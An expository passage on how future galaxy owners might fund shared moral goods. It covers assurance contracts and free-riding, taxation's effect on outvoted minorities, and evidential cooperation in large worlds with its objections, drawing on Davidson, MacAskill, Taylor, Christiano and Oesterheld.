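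Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor expect linear preferences to matter most in the end, partly because people who value extra resources less and less may sell their distant galaxies to people who don't. But MacAskill is also developing what he calls the saturation view, which he described to 80,000 Hours. On this view, each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value, so the best future contains many different kinds. He doesn't claim that the view is correct. If people came to accept it, contributors to a common pool would have a reason to fund unusual ideas of a good life after funding many copies of the popular ones.

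### Why voluntary agreements tend to fail

Every galaxy owner would like to free-ride, letting the others fund the shared good while she spends her own resources on her simulations. Lighthouse builders could recover some of their costs by charging ships that used the harbour, but there is no way to charge people for being glad that a distant civilisation is happy.

An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by having signers pay only if enough people sign. If the contract requires every signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it, but with a threshold of 90%, each person can decline to sign and hope that enough others will.

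For example, suppose 1,000 people value the shared good 1% as much as their private goods. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, and $900 goes to the shared good, which is worth $9 to each person. Anything paid beyond the first $900 is wasted. A person's signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case she gains $8. If 900 or more others sign, she loses $1 for nothing. She will be indifferent between signing and not signing if

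8 × (chance that exactly 899 others sign) = chance that at least 900 others sign.

If everyone is equally likely to sign, this holds when each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds about a third of the time. It is also possible that nobody signs, because one signature alone achieves nothing.

In a larger group, one signature is less likely to be decisive, so people need a larger gain to make signing worthwhile. With 100 million people who give the shared good a weight of 0.1%, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. With a weight of 0.001%, the equation gives only about a 0.1% chance of success, even though each signer would get $900 worth of value for $1. Forethought's text gives an even lower chance, apparently by mistake. Small groups also have trouble if the gain is small. By the same equation, a hundred people who gave a rare value a weight of 1/50 would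 collect 90 signatures only about 1% of the time.

Cleverer contracts don't seem to fix this. The organiser could pay people who sign if the contract fails, but each person would still hope that it succeeded without them. An outside donor could match contributions, but that money has to come from somewhere. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, within some classes of one-round schemes, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid.

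Superintelligent AI could make contracts easier to negotiate and enforce, but it might also create a new way to cheat. If people can edit their own desires, someone who expects to be asked for money could stop caring about the shared good, truthfully say she doesn't value it, and let the others pay for what she used to want. If everybody did this, nobody would want the good any more. An organiser could commit in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about it, but people might rush to edit their desires first.

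Social pressure is another way to get owners to contribute, but Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor doubt that it works in communities of more than a few hundred or a few thousand people. That limit matters less for a rare value system, which may have no more followers than that. Mohist groups collected contributions and expelled members who neglected their duties, and British Quakers raised money through correspondents who already trusted each other. A small, close-knit minority may therefore be better at funding a moral good its members share than a scattered minority of the same size or the public at large.

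### Taxation and the outvoted minority

Governments solve the free-rider problem by making people pay. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor favour spreading power widely and letting one or a few elected governments tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. A world of millions of independent territories would spread power just as widely, but nobody in it could make the others contribute.

Christiano had already argued for taxation on these grounds in *moral public goods*. He thinks the argument supports redistributing perhaps 30% to 70% of income, but not 99%. Governments can also free-ride on each other. He suggests that if people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a treaty that made them all send 50%.

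Some readers doubted that real people are like the nobles. One suspected that Christiano had invented people who were just charitable enough to vote for redistribution but not to give. Another asked why governments coordinate on pollution and arms control but hardly on foreign aid, though they later conceded that the World Bank was an exception. If taxpayers care less about distant strangers than the model assumes, they won't vote to give up most of their wealth to help them.

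Taxation is most dangerous for a minority that already takes its values seriously. Suppose that 0.1% of the 10 billion people in the earlier example hold a rare insight and would rather act on it than simulate themselves. Without a tax, each could spend at least $9,600 on it, or $96 billion altogether. If the majority votes for the tax that suits it best, the government takes $9,900 from each of them and leaves $100 for basics. They have nothing left to spend on the insight, and the $99 billion they pay in tax goes to a good that they may consider worthless.

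Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that a minority's taxes may pay for goods it doesn't care about while the goods it does care about go unfunded. They don't expect people to coordinate mostly on things that others find harmful, because most people's values don't directly conflict. Christiano admits that purely selfish people would lose from redistribution, but this doesn't trouble him much. A society should be more concerned if the losers are people who have noticed a moral mistake that everyone else is making.

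One possible compromise is to require everybody to contribute but let each taxpayer choose the cause. People would fund the moral good they valued most, even if few others valued it. The government would still have to decide what counted as a moral good, since a selfish person could claim that simulations of himself were a noble cause. A majority could use the same power to exclude a cause that reflected a real moral insight but looked strange to them.

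### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Taxation can't give a sole ruler the gains from coordination, because nobody else on Earth has anything to contribute. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might persuade even him. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), developed it under a different name. It rests on three premises:

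- The universe is very large, perhaps infinite. If so, there are probably many beings, too far away for us ever to contact, who make decisions in much the same way as any given person here.
- A choice can matter because of what it reveals, as well as what it causes. Imagine that you and a near-copy of yourself must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. Each of you does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but you both do better if you both cooperate. Since your copy thinks as you do, your decision to cooperate is strong evidence that your copy will cooperate too. Evidential decision theory takes this as a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about, so it tells you to refuse.
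- Good and bad things matter wherever they happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* notes that many ethical theories accept this, including most forms of consequentialism.

If the ruler accepts all three, spending a dollar on simulations of himself is evidence that similar beings elsewhere are spending theirs on simulations of themselves, which are worthless to him. Spending it instead on a good they all value is evidence that they are doing the same, and he values that good wherever it exists. He can't free-ride, because keeping his dollar would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs.

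To judge whether this is worth it, he divides the number of similar decision-makers who share his wider values by the number who also share his private ones. If the ratio is a million and he values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as the shared good, a dollar spent on the shared good is worth 1,000 times as much to him as one spent on himself, as in the galaxy example. Forethought suggests the true multiplier could exceed 10³⁰.

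ECL would also change which values count as rare, because a view that only a hundred people hold on Earth could be common among civilisations elsewhere. A ruler who reasoned this way would then have a strong reason to fund it. But someone with a rare and correct insight might also have to spend some of her resources on what other civilisations wanted. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives the example of distant beings who want lots of green triangles in our part of the universe because they find it funny. If those beings met the conditions for cooperation, we would have a reason to make green triangles.

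Any civilisation that lasts needs survival, knowledge and a growing population, and MacAskill worries that its members may come to value these for their own sake. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says it would be "a terrible shame" if everyone ended up funding things that were only useful as means. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor are somewhat more hopeful, because a good that appeals to very different kinds of minds is more likely to be the right one than a good that appeals only to humans.

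### Why many people reject it

Many academic philosophers prefer causal decision theory. They point to cases in which treating a choice as evidence seems to give bad advice. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a medical condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan would enjoy smoking, and giving it up would not protect her. But evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because it would be a sign that she has the condition. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that she can already feel the desire to smoke, so the act of smoking tells her nothing more.

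Causal decision theory also has awkward cases. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing it can't make him a psychopath, so causal decision theory arguably tells him to press it, even though he would then expect to die. The FAQ concludes that nobody should be very confident in causal decision theory. It also cites an argument by MacAskill and others that even a small chance that evidential decision theory is correct is reason enough to follow it, because so much more is at stake if it is correct.

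Another doubt is whether one person's choice is much evidence about anybody else's. The FAQ argues that weak links add up if they are independent. For example, if each of a million balls independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being blue, there are almost certainly plenty of blue ones.

This reply doesn't meet an objection in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), which argues that people's decisions may be linked mostly to those of beings who share their values. If so, most of the decision-makers whose choices are linked to the ruler's want the same things he does, and the multiplier could fall from a million to nearly 1. He would then go back to making simulations of himself. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree among themselves about how closely decisions and values are linked, and therefore about the size of the multiplier.

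It is also unclear what it would mean for beings who have never met and face different choices to cooperate. The FAQ expresses hope that they could all commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, but it mentions unpublished work arguing that the differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. An infinite universe raises another problem. If infinitely many copies of you each gain a dollar, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if they each gain two. The FAQ responds that nearly every ethical theory that gives weight to distant beings has this problem.

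According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, some of the work on ECL took place there, but it is not currently a research priority. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the argument makes him more optimistic about the future, but that he wouldn't put much weight on it even if he could find no flaw in it. The argument depends on future people holding a particular decision theory and particular beliefs about the cosmos, and then being persuaded by an argument that he and his friends had come up with in a pub a couple of months earlier.
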